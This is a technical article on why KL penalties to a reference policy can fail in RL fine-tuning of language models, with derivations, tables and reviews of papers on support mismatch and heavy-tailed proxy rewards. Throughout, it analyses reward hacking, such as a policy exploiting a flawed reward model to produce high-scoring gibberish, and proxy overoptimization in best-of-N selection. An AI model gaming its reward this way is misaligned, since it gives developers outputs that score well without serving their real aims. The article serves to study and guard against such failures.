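# When KL penalties to a reference policy fail under support mismatch

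## The penalty for departing from a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A policy is the rule that gives each possible output its probability. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers who fine-tune a language model this way start from one that already writes sensible text. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the reference policy, a fixed model that also writes sensible text. The usual measure of how far the new policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

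The penalty becomes unreliable when the trained policy puts noticeable probability on outputs to which the reference gives almost zero or zero probability. This is called support mismatch, because a distribution's support is the set of outputs to which it gives probability above zero. The penalty can then be infinite, too small to matter, or badly estimated, depending on the direction of the divergence, how extreme the reward gets, and where the reference came from.

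### The objective

For a single prompt, training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(policy‖ref)

where ref is the reference policy and

KL(policy‖ref) = Σ policy(y) · log( policy(y) / ref(y) )

with the sum running over all responses y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability ratio, t. A response with t = 1 is as likely under the policy as under the reference, and one with t = 100 is a hundred times likelier. The divergence is therefore the average of log t over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The developer picks β, a positive number, which is the price in reward of one nat. Swapping the two policies gives a different quantity, which treats rare outputs differently.

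No program can sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the penalty from samples. In the usual method, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the program draws a response from the policy and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), once under the policy and once under the reference. The difference between the two sums is log t for that response. The penalty can then be subtracted from the reward, so that each response receives r(y) − β log t. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is spread over its tokens.

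The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same run. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, replace the reference periodically so that the policy can move far from its starting point while staying close to its current reference.

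### Why developers pay for closeness

Most rewards in this kind of training are proxies. The true reward is whatever the designers want, and nobody can compute it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained with those predictions as its reward. A reward model trained on samples from the reference policy has little data on other kinds of output, so its predictions are most reliable on outputs like those samples.

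Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave this reasoning in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the penalty to a learned reward for text. They also printed samples from a run without the penalty. The reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews, which scored short continuations of passages from novels for positive sentiment. The policy generated the same string of gibberish, ending in "easily easily easily!", for three unrelated passages, and its outputs had a mean score equivalent to 99.97% positive. Rewarding randomness instead of closeness to the reference policy produced more varied gibberish with about the same score.

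That example is extreme, since nothing held the policy back. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a series of summarisers against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people's judgements diverged from the reward model's predictions until the two were negatively correlated.

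The penalty also helps keep the policy's responses varied, which would be useful even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy maximising expected reward alone puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration does not prevent this, because the collapsed policy is optimal for that objective. Penalising departure from a varied reference changes the objective.

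Not everyone uses the penalty. Where a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, the reward is harder to fool, so unreliable scores are a weaker reason for including it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mainly uses rewards of this kind and sets β to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several 2025 papers that report better performance with no KL term. The penalty is still standard in RLHF. As of 2026, Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularisation, present in most implementations.

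### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution, and a short calculation finds it. Define

Z = Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

optimum(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a normaliser, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit. Taking logarithms of the second line gives r(y)/β = log optimum(y) − log ref(y) + log Z. Substitute this for the reward in the objective and the reference cancels, which leaves

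objective = β log Z − β · KL(policy‖optimum)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals the optimum. So the best policy is the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β). A neural network usually cannot represent this optimum exactly. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same identity to show that maximising the objective then means finding the representable policy with the smallest KL divergence to the optimum.

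When β is very large, the optimal policy is nearly the same as the reference. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference supports. For a pass/fail reward, Dymetman shows that this limit is the reference conditioned on passing, so failing responses have zero probability and passing ones keep their relative probabilities.

The exponential makes the optimum sensitive to small differences in reward. If one response scores higher than another by Δ, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first over the second by exp(Δ/β). Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. One extra standard deviation of reward therefore multiplies the odds by e^10, about 22,000, in the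 first case and by roughly 3 × 10^14 in the second. A penalised optimum can thus be very far from its reference, though training may stop short of it. On their sentiment task, where they could estimate the optimum, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between it and the trained policy after two million sampled continuations, and longer training largely closed that gap.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior distribution over responses, the factor exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. If the reward never exceeds zero, exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that response y is acceptable. For example, r(y) might be the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, which makes exp(r(y)) the probability itself. When β = 1, conditioning the reference on acceptability gives exactly the optimum,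 and the training objective is a lower bound on the log-probability that a sample from the reference is acceptable. Variational inference uses the same kind of bound to approximate posteriors that are too complicated to compute.

The algebra is correct. The paper also argues that the method works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward. One reason it gives is that reward maximisation alone makes language models degenerate, but this reason looks weaker now that several groups have dropped the penalty when training on checkable rewards and reported gains. The Bayesian reading is still useful for understanding support. A response with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, and one with a tiny prior needs overwhelming evidence to become common. In fine-tuning, the evidence is the reward, and a learned reward is trained on the least data for responses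 that the reference rarely produces.

### Support, strict and practical

Support mismatch can be strict or practical. In strict mismatch, the policy assigns positive probability to outputs that have exactly zero probability under the reference. The denominator of the ratio t is then zero, and the derivation of the optimum no longer covers the policy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore states the result only for policies whose support lies inside the reference's. In practical mismatch, the reference probability is positive but so small that t is very large.

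Theoretical work often rules out the strict form by assumption. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes that the reference has full support, meaning it gives every response nonzero probability. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, makes the stronger assumption that the reference probability of every available action is at or above a fixed floor. A floor of 0.001 keeps t for any one action at or below 1,000. Such a floor is reasonable for a short menu of actions, but it gives little protection over long sequences because the bounds multiply, so the ratio can reach 10^30 after ten actions.

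Full support is a fair assumption for language models. At each token, the network computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token, and therefore every finite response, has nonzero probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point but adds that many correct answers have such low probability that sampling will practically never produce them.

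Their measurements show how fast the probabilities shrink. They took solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and computed the probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model assigns to them. They reported this as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each step. Solutions by DeepSeek-R1, on problems that the base model could itself solve, had a perplexity of 1.24. At that rate, the probability of a solution falls to e^−1000 after about 4,650 tokens. Solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, on problems that neither the base model nor its fine-tuned descendant solved, had a perplexity of 8.76, and their probability falls that far after about 460 tokens. Double-precision arithmetic rounds e^−1000, which is about 10^−434, to zero. Programs avoid this by adding log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities.

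Mismatch appears in the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, or in the total probability of a class of responses, such as all those in a certain language or all those that solve a certain problem. A tiny probability for one long response is not by itself a sign of mismatch, because any particular long text is improbable, including a typical sample from the reference. If the policy and the reference both give a response probability e^−1000, then t = 1 and that response shows no mismatch.

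Sampling gives a natural boundary between a class of outputs that is rare and one that is practically absent. If the class has total probability s, then n independent samples include at least one member with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, which is small when s is far below 1/n. Wu and colleagues apply this rule to correct answers, and count a question as accessible only if the chance of solving it exceeds some threshold ε. Practical support needs a similar threshold, which depends on how many samples anyone will draw.

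Altering a language model's softmax output can still produce probabilities of exactly zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes several common sampling rules that do this. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. A reference truncated in any of these ways gives the discarded tokens probability zero, so a policy with an unaltered softmax is in strict mismatch with it. A filtered reference, such as the pass-only distribution in Dymetman's limit, creates the same mismatch.

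Policies for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies at a joint, come close to strict mismatch more easily than language models do. Many are Gaussian, centred on a preferred action with standard deviation σ. The density is never zero, but at a distance d from the centre it is only exp(−d²/2σ²) times its peak, which is e^−50 at ten standard deviations and below e^−1000 at forty-five. If σ = 0.01 and actions run from −1 to 1, forty-five standard deviations is less than a quarter of the range. A single action can therefore bring a policy as close to strict mismatch as hundreds or thousands of tokens would bring a language model. In the limit of zero spread, the policy becomes deterministic, and two deterministic policies that choose different actions have no support in common.

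### A worked example

A small example lets us compare penalties numerically. Let B be a set of responses with total probability q = 10^−6 under the reference. The trained policy gives B probability α = 0.01. It keeps the reference's relative probabilities within B and outside B, so the ratio t takes only two values. A variant changes only q, to 10^−100.

| | Main case | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of B, q | 10^−6 | 10^−100 |
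| Policy probability of B, α | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| t inside B, α/q | 10^4 | 10^98 |
| t outside B, (1 − α)/(1 − q) | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |

Ten thousand samples from the reference would have about a 1% chance of including any member of B in the main case, and virtually no chance in the variant. The same number of samples from the policy would include about a hundred members of B in either case.

Both values of q are realistic. Suppose the responses in B follow some pattern that the reference continues with probability 0.1 at each token. The probability falls to 10^−6 after six tokens and 10^−100 after a hundred. The shape of the policy is also realistic, since it is the exact optimum for a reward that takes one value on B and a lower one everywhere else. B might consist of gibberish that a reward model scores too highly, or of correct proofs that the reference almost never produces. The KL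 penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the reference.

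## How KL prices outputs the reference rarely or never produces

### When the reference probability is zero

If the reference gives a response zero probability and the policy gives it any probability, that response's term in KL(policy‖ref) is infinite, and so is the whole penalty. No finite reward can offset this, so the best policy never produces the response, however good it is. Lowering β does not help unless β is exactly zero.

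*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference never solves a problem, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, then the optimal policy on that problem is the reference itself. Every policy with a finite KL penalty also fails on the problem and earns zero reward, so the best one is the reference, which has the smallest penalty. The proof also covers a reward for getting at least one success in k attempts, so encouraging varied attempts does not help.

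Researchers call KL(policy‖ref) the reverse KL and KL(ref‖policy) the forward KL. The reverse KL becomes infinite when the policy gives any probability to an output that the reference never produces. This can be useful in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset and the reference is the behaviour policy that produced the data. The dataset holds no evidence about actions that the behaviour policy never takes. In *ReFORM*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) prove that any finite limit on reverse KL keeps the learned policy inside the behaviour policy's support. They also prove that such a limit is stricter than necessary, since a policy can stay inside the support and still have an arbitrarily large KL. They object that KL holds a policy back when the best action is one that the behaviour policy rarely takes.

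### When the reference probability is almost zero

For a small share of the policy's outputs, though, the penalty just above zero is weak. In the worked example, the policy gives the set B a probability α and the reference gives it q, so

KL(policy‖ref) = α · log(α/q) + (1 − α) · log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

With α = 0.01 and q = 10^−6, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, for a total of 0.082 nats. The second term is negative because the policy produces outputs outside B slightly less often than the reference does. With q = 10^−100, B is 10^94 times rarer under the reference, but the penalty is only about 27 times larger, at 2.25 nats.

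A policy that drops half of what the reference produces and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. That is more than eight times the penalty in the main case, although this policy produces nothing that would be unusual for the reference.

The KL from placing 1% of responses in B stays low because the logarithm turns a ratio of 10^4 into 9.2 and a ratio of 10^98 into 226, and because those amounts apply to only that 1%. q would have to be about e^−1006 for a 1% share to produce a KL of even 10 nats. Moving the policy entirely onto B produces a much larger KL of log(1/q), which is 13.8 nats in the main case and 230 in the variant. An offline learner that has found a rare good action faces this larger KL because it should take the action nearly every time.

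### The marginal penalty

The total penalty does not determine how much probability B ends up with. That depends on the marginal penalty, which is how fast the penalty rises as the policy adds probability to one output. KL is one member of a family, the f-divergences, whose marginal penalties behave very differently. Each has the form

D(policy, ref) = Σ ref(y) · f(t(y))

where t(y) is the probability ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −log t gives forward KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) studies the usual training objective with this general divergence in place of KL.

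Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability, δ, from one response to another. Expected reward changes by δ times the difference between their rewards. The penalty changes by βδ times the difference between their values of f′(t), because the derivative of ref(y) · f(policy(y)/ref(y)) with respect to policy(y) is f′(t). At the optimum no such move can help, so the two changes must cancel for every pair of responses. This means that

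reward = β · f′(t) + constant

with the same constant for every response to a given prompt. For reverse KL, f′(t) is log t + 1, and solving for t gives back the reference reweighted by exp(reward/β).

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves the condition and uses it to train language models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. The theorem assumes that the reference gives every response positive probability, and that the marginal penalty is invertible and has no finite value at t = 0. The requirement on the marginal penalty rules out total variation and chi-squared. Under those two divergences, the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability, and the condition then holds only for the remaining responses.

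| Divergence | f(t) | Marginal penalty, f′(t) | Behaviour for large t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 2(t − 1) | grows as 2t |
| Reverse KL | t log t | log t + 1 | grows as log t |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(t − 1) | −½ below t = 1, ½ above | constant at ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ · [t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | ½ · log(2t/(1 + t)) | levels off at about 0.35 |
| Forward KL | −log t | −1/t | rises towards 0 |

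The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL from two distributions to their midpoint. Wang and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, so their version levels off at 0.69. Only differences in f′ affect the optimum, so the extra 1 for reverse KL doesn't matter and forward KL can have a negative marginal penalty.

Chi-squared is the only divergence here whose marginal penalty grows linearly with the ratio t, and its theoretical guarantees depend on this. For reverse KL, multiplying t by ten always adds 2.3 to the marginal penalty, whether t goes from 1 to 10 or from 10^97 to 10^98. The marginal penalties of the other three are bounded, so beyond a certain point an output can become rarer under the reference with almost no increase in the marginal penalty for producing it.

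### How much reward it takes

The optimality condition also gives the reward advantage B needs to receive a given share of the probability. If every response in B scores higher than every response outside it by the same amount, Δ, then the required Δ is β times the difference between f′(t) inside B and f′(t) outside it.

| Divergence | Δ for a 1% share, q = 10^−6 | Δ for a 1% share, q = 10^−100 | Δ for a 99% share, q = 10^−6 |
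|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 20,000β | 2 × 10^98 β | 2,000,000β |
| Reverse KL | 9.2β | 226β | 18β |
| Total variation | β | β | β |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.35β | 0.35β | 2.3β |
| Forward KL | 1.0β | 1.0β | 100β |

The total variation entry is the same throughout because the marginal penalty is constant. When the advantage is exactly β, every share from q upwards is therefore equally good.

Under reverse KL, raising B's probability from one in a million to 1% takes a reward advantage of 9.2β, and raising it from 1% to 99% takes about another 9.2β. When q = 10^−100, B needs an advantage of 226β to reach 1% but only 235β to reach 99%. At 200β, its share would still be below 10^−13. B is therefore practically absent from the optimum until its advantage nears a threshold, and increasing that advantage by about another 4% then makes B dominant.

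Whether 226β is large depends on β. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries, which makes 226β about 23 standard deviations of the reward. A reward model is unlikely to give a reward that large. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, 226β is about 0.23, less than a quarter of the gap between a right and a wrong answer when the reward is 1 or 0.

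They tested the underlying formula on a small simulated problem with two good outputs. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The optimum should favour the rarer output once β falls below the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policies did switch to the rarer output as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

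Rare outputs do worse when their rewards are no higher than those of common ones. Two outputs with equal rewards have equal values of f′(t) and, for every divergence in the table except total variation, equal values of t. They therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues prove this for both directions of KL and point out that it describes training on checkable answers, where every correct solution scores 1. *SAGE* (2026) is a method for eliciting the rare correct solutions that such training neglects.

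Their remedy is to offset the penalty. Each output whose reward passes a threshold receives a new reward, which includes β times the log of the ratio of a chosen good output's reference probability to its own. The optimal policy then gives all the good outputs equal probability. This works only inside the support, because an output with zero reference probability would need an infinite offset. The method also relies on the reward to identify good outputs. If a flawed reward model scores gibberish above the threshold, the method removes the penalty that was suppressing it.

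A large enough reward advantage also lets one kind of output displace the rest. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group a model's solutions into strategies, sets that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. They prove that for a reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength, some finite ratio of reward gap to β is enough to put nearly all the probability on one strategy. The theorem assumes fixed rewards for each strategy and a reference that supports all of them. It does not show that the ratio is small, and the table shows how much the ratio can vary. If the winning strategy starts with a probability of one in a million, reaching a 99% share requires a reward gap of 18β under reverse KL and 2.3β under Jensen–Shannon. If it starts at 10^−100, the gap rises to 235β under reverse KL but stays at 2.3β under Jensen–Shannon.

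### Forward KL

Forward KL averages −log t over outputs from the reference, so an output that the reference never produces does not enter the average. Putting probability on that output increases the penalty only because it leaves less probability for other outputs. In the worked example, forward KL is about 0.010 nats for both q = 10^−6 and q = 10^−100, and it would be about the same for q = 0.

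The forward KL penalty is heavy in the opposite case, when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference produces. Suppose the reference produces a class of outputs 1% of the time and the policy cuts this to one in a million. Forward KL is then 0.082 nats, the same as reverse KL for B, because the two distributions have swapped places. If the policy never produces the class, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is 0.010 nats.

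This contrast is why forward KL is commonly described as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking (a mode is a region of high probability). Reverse KL still penalizes a policy for collapsing to a single mode, although *TMPO* (2026), a method for fine-tuning image generators, concludes from a term-by-term comparison that it does not. An output with zero policy probability contributes nothing to reverse KL, but its probability must move to other outputs, which raises t there. A policy that keeps only outputs with total reference probability m has a reverse KL of at least log(1/m), which is 4.6 nats when m is 1%. The paper also credits forward KL with a guarantee from Pinsker's inequality, that a KL of δ limits the change in any output's probability to √(δ/2), but this holds for reverse KL too.

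The labels are even less reliable for penalties on a reward objective. They come from problems where someone fits a simple distribution, such as a single Gaussian, to a complicated one and cannot match it exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can match its target under either direction, so the shape of the target matters more. With a forward KL penalty, solving the optimality condition for t gives

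optimum(y) = β · ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. This optimum can concentrate on rare outputs more readily than the reverse KL optimum does. If B has an advantage of 2β, forward KL gives it about half of the probability, however small q is. Reverse KL with q = 10^−6 gives it about seven in a million. When an output has the highest reward and zero reference probability, the forward optimum may include it as well.

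Some developers choose forward KL for its mass-covering reputation, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on checkable answers, may have penalised forward KL by accident. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and got better results from reverse KL. Its explanation is that forward KL kept the outputs too random. That is plausible, but this is one comparison on one small model, and it does not separate the effect on rare outputs from the effect on common ones.

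### Forward KL with a fixed dataset

The most detailed analysis of forward KL under limited data is by Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. In a contextual bandit, a policy sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward, whose mean here is between 0 and 1. The dataset contains actions drawn from the reference and noisy observations of their rewards. The algorithm estimates each action's reward and lowers the estimate by a margin, which is wider for actions with fewer observations. It then computes the best policy for these pessimistic estimates under the forward KL penalty. The number of observations it needs to come within a small ε of the best possible objective grows as 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, while earlier work had only shown 1/ε². The paper also proves a lower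 bound, which shows that no method can improve on 1/ε when the penalty is strong enough.

The proof assumes that every action has positive reference probability, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. Rare actions can still weaken the guarantee, because when the algorithm estimates each action separately, the bound contains a factor C², where C is the largest value of t under the best policy. If the best policy were the one in the worked example, C² would be 10^8 in the main case and 10^196 in the variant. The guarantee for the variant would be correct but of no practical use. Whether the bound needs the square is still an open question.

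An appendix takes up references without full support. Suppose there are two actions, the reference always takes the first, and the first pays nothing. The second pays 1. A policy that takes the second action with probability s has the objective

s + β · log(1 − s)

If β is 1 or more, the penalty outweighs the reward and the best s is zero. If β is below 1, the best s is 1 − β. With β = 0.1, the best policy takes the second action 90% of the time, although the reference never takes it.

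No algorithm can discover this from the data, because every observation is of the first action. The dataset would look the same if the second action's reward were 0, and the best s would then be 0. Guessing wrong leaves the policy well short of the optimum. At β = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.67 if the policy never takes the second action and that action's reward is 1. It is 0.23 if the policy takes the action 90% of the time and the reward is 0. Zhao and colleagues solve the problem by explicitly allowing only actions that the reference supports, a limit that reverse KL imposes automatically.

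In language-model training, unlike in this setting, the policy produces new outputs and receives scores for them. But in RLHF, the reward model's score for an unsupported output is largely a guess, and a forward KL penalty does little to stop the policy from optimizing for it.

### Between almost zero and zero

Reverse KL avoids that problem when the reference probability is exactly zero, but not when it is just above zero. Suppose two references agree on everything except B, which has probability 10^−100 under one and zero under the other. No feasible amount of sampling could tell them apart. If responses in B have a reward advantage of 300β, the best policy for the first reference produces B almost every time, while the best policy for the second never does. With β = 0.001, that advantage is only 0.3.

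Truncated sampling can turn the first reference into the second because it replaces tiny probabilities with zeros. If B consists of correct proofs, truncation puts them permanently out of reach. Without truncation, the optimum would favour them, though training would still have to sample one before the reward could have any effect. If B is gibberish that the reward model overrates, the zeros keep it out. Under the untruncated reference, only a penalty of 226β per response offsets the mistaken reward when B makes up 1% of the policy's outputs.

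## Rare outputs with very high reward

So far, every output in B has had the same reward advantage. A learned reward can also have a long upper tail, where outputs that are rarer under the reference can score higher. The KL penalty for using an output grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so if rewards grow faster than that, a policy can gain a large reward for almost no penalty.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. In that case, for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target. If the true reward is light-tailed, any improvement in its average over the reference vanishes under these policies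 as the KL shrinks to zero.

### Building the policy

Suppose that a response drawn from the reference has a proxy reward above x with probability x^−2, for every x ≥ 1. The mean reward is then 2. For a high threshold s, responses that score above s have total reference probability s^−2 and an average reward of 2s. Consider a policy that produces these responses with probability 10/s and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities. These responses contribute (10/s) × 2s = 20 to the policy's mean reward, whatever s is.

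With α = 10/s and q = s^−2, the KL formula from the worked example simplifies to about (10/s) · (log(10s) − 1).

| Threshold s | Reference probability above s | Policy probability above s | Rise in mean reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^−8 | 10^−3 | about 20 | 0.0105 |
| 10^6 | 10^−12 | 10^−5 | about 20 | 0.00015 |
| 10^8 | 10^−16 | 10^−7 | about 20 | 0.000002 |

Going down the table, the probability ratio t above the threshold grows from 10^5 to 10^9, but its logarithm less than doubles, while the share of responses it applies to falls by a factor of 10,000. Larger gains also require little KL divergence. Replacing 10/s with 1,000/s raises the mean by about 2,000, and at s = 10^8 the KL divergence is 0.00024 nats.

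The average proxy reward rises from 2 to 22, but the average true reward hardly changes. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, shifting 10/s of the probability can change its average by at most 10/s, which is 0.00001 at s = 10^6.

The general proof follows the same steps. Raising the probability of scoring above s to c/s adds at least about c to the mean reward, because each such response scores more than s. The KL is at most about (c/s) · log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of scoring above s. For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of s, so the KL goes to zero as s increases. With an exponential tail, where p = e^−s, log(1/p) equals s and the KL stays near c.

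To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues multiply the reference policy's probability of each whole response by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. The KL between the new policy and the reference policy then equals the KL between their reward distributions. A model that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over complete responses, so a policy with these probabilities exists.

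When β is fixed, the penalised objective has no maximum. The normaliser Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies. A policy that always scores above 10^6 has a KL of only 27.6 nats and an average reward of two million, so the low-KL policies are not especially good by this objective. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect that training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the KL. They are more worried about training that caps the KL, or that keeps adjusting β to hold the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy at its KL limit can still raise its average reward by making its rare outputs more extreme.

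### Light tails and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality

KL does limit how far a light-tailed reward can rise. The reason is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any numerical function h of the response:

average of h under the policy ≤ KL(policy‖ref) + log(average of exp(h) under ref)

This result follows from the identity used earlier to find the best policy, which shows that the objective can never exceed log Z when h is the reward and β = 1. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) states the result with the condition that the average of exp(h) under the reference is finite.

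Now let the error be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and set h to λ times the error's distance from its reference mean, for some positive λ. Dividing by λ gives

rise in average error ≤ ( KL(policy‖ref) + log M(λ) ) / λ

where M(λ), an exponential moment, is the reference average of exp(λ · (error − mean error)). Every λ gives a valid bound, so we can choose the one that makes it smallest. For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, log M(λ) is λ²σ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives

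rise in average error ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

With σ = 1 and a KL of 0.00015 nats, the error can rise by at most 0.017. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for the reward itself when the reward's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. If the tails are somewhat heavier, closer to exponential, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL.

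For a heavy-tailed error, M(λ) is infinite for every positive λ. The inequality is still true, but its right-hand side is infinite, so it limits nothing. No better proof could repair this, because the policies in the table raise the mean by 20 at a KL as small as we like. An exponential distribution with the same mean of 2 behaves quite differently, since raising its mean by 20 takes at least 7.6 nats. (A chi-squared penalty needs only a finite variance to limit the error, as a later section explains.)

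### When optimisation improves the true reward

A limit on the error does not guarantee that the true reward improves. However, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward, meaning that a response's true reward gives no information about the proxy's error on it. The theorem's formal statement omits this assumption, but the section heading and discussion include it.

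Independence matters because the optimum reweights the reference by exp((true reward + error)/β), which is exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). If true reward and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how the distribution of true reward changes. For an optimum to exist at every small β, the tails must also fall faster than every exponential, as Gaussian tails do.

Kwa and colleagues say that the error and the true reward don't seem to be independent in practice, and they give an example of how this can cause problems. The true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then finds mediocre responses with large errors. They give 0 as the limit of the average true reward, but it should be 1, because responses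 near the top of that range need the least error to reach a given proxy reward. With either limit, the average stops growing, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward.

Best-of-N sampling is a convenient way to study these effects. It draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Mroueh shows that its KL from the reference is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.2 nats for N = 512. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens as N grows when the true reward is bounded and the proxy's error is independent of it. With Gaussian error, the selected response's true reward approaches the maximum. With Laplace error, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed error, it eventually returns to the reference's average.

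Simulations in both papers fit this pattern. Kwa and colleagues tested N up to 65,536 and found that true reward kept rising when the error was normally distributed. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, true reward peaked at around a hundred or a thousand samples and then declined. The decline can start at a very large N. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, and found no decline up to N = 512, where their simulations stopped, although in theory a decline must eventually occur.

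When the error depends on the true reward, the outcome can be worse than the reference's average. Gui and colleagues show that if Gaussian errors vary most among the worst responses, a large enough N selects worse responses than random choice would. A learned reward could plausibly have this defect, since it may score nonsense erratically. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found a similar split without assuming independence. When the true reward and the error are jointly Gaussian and the true reward varies more, selecting for the proxy still increases the true reward without limit. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors go with low true reward, selecting for the proxy drives the true reward to its minimum. Their work extends a separate proof in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) that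 the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure becomes useless or harmful.

So a KL penalty can also fail without a heavy-tailed reward. The decline in the summarisation experiment described earlier, for example, does not require one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains such cases.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Llama sequences are the more relevant test because the theorem concerns rewards under the reference policy, and a sensible reference policy would not generate random tokens.

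Starling's scores for the Llama sequences were approximately normal, and so were the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens had an outlier and a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but the data were consistent with either a light-tailed or a heavy-tailed distribution.

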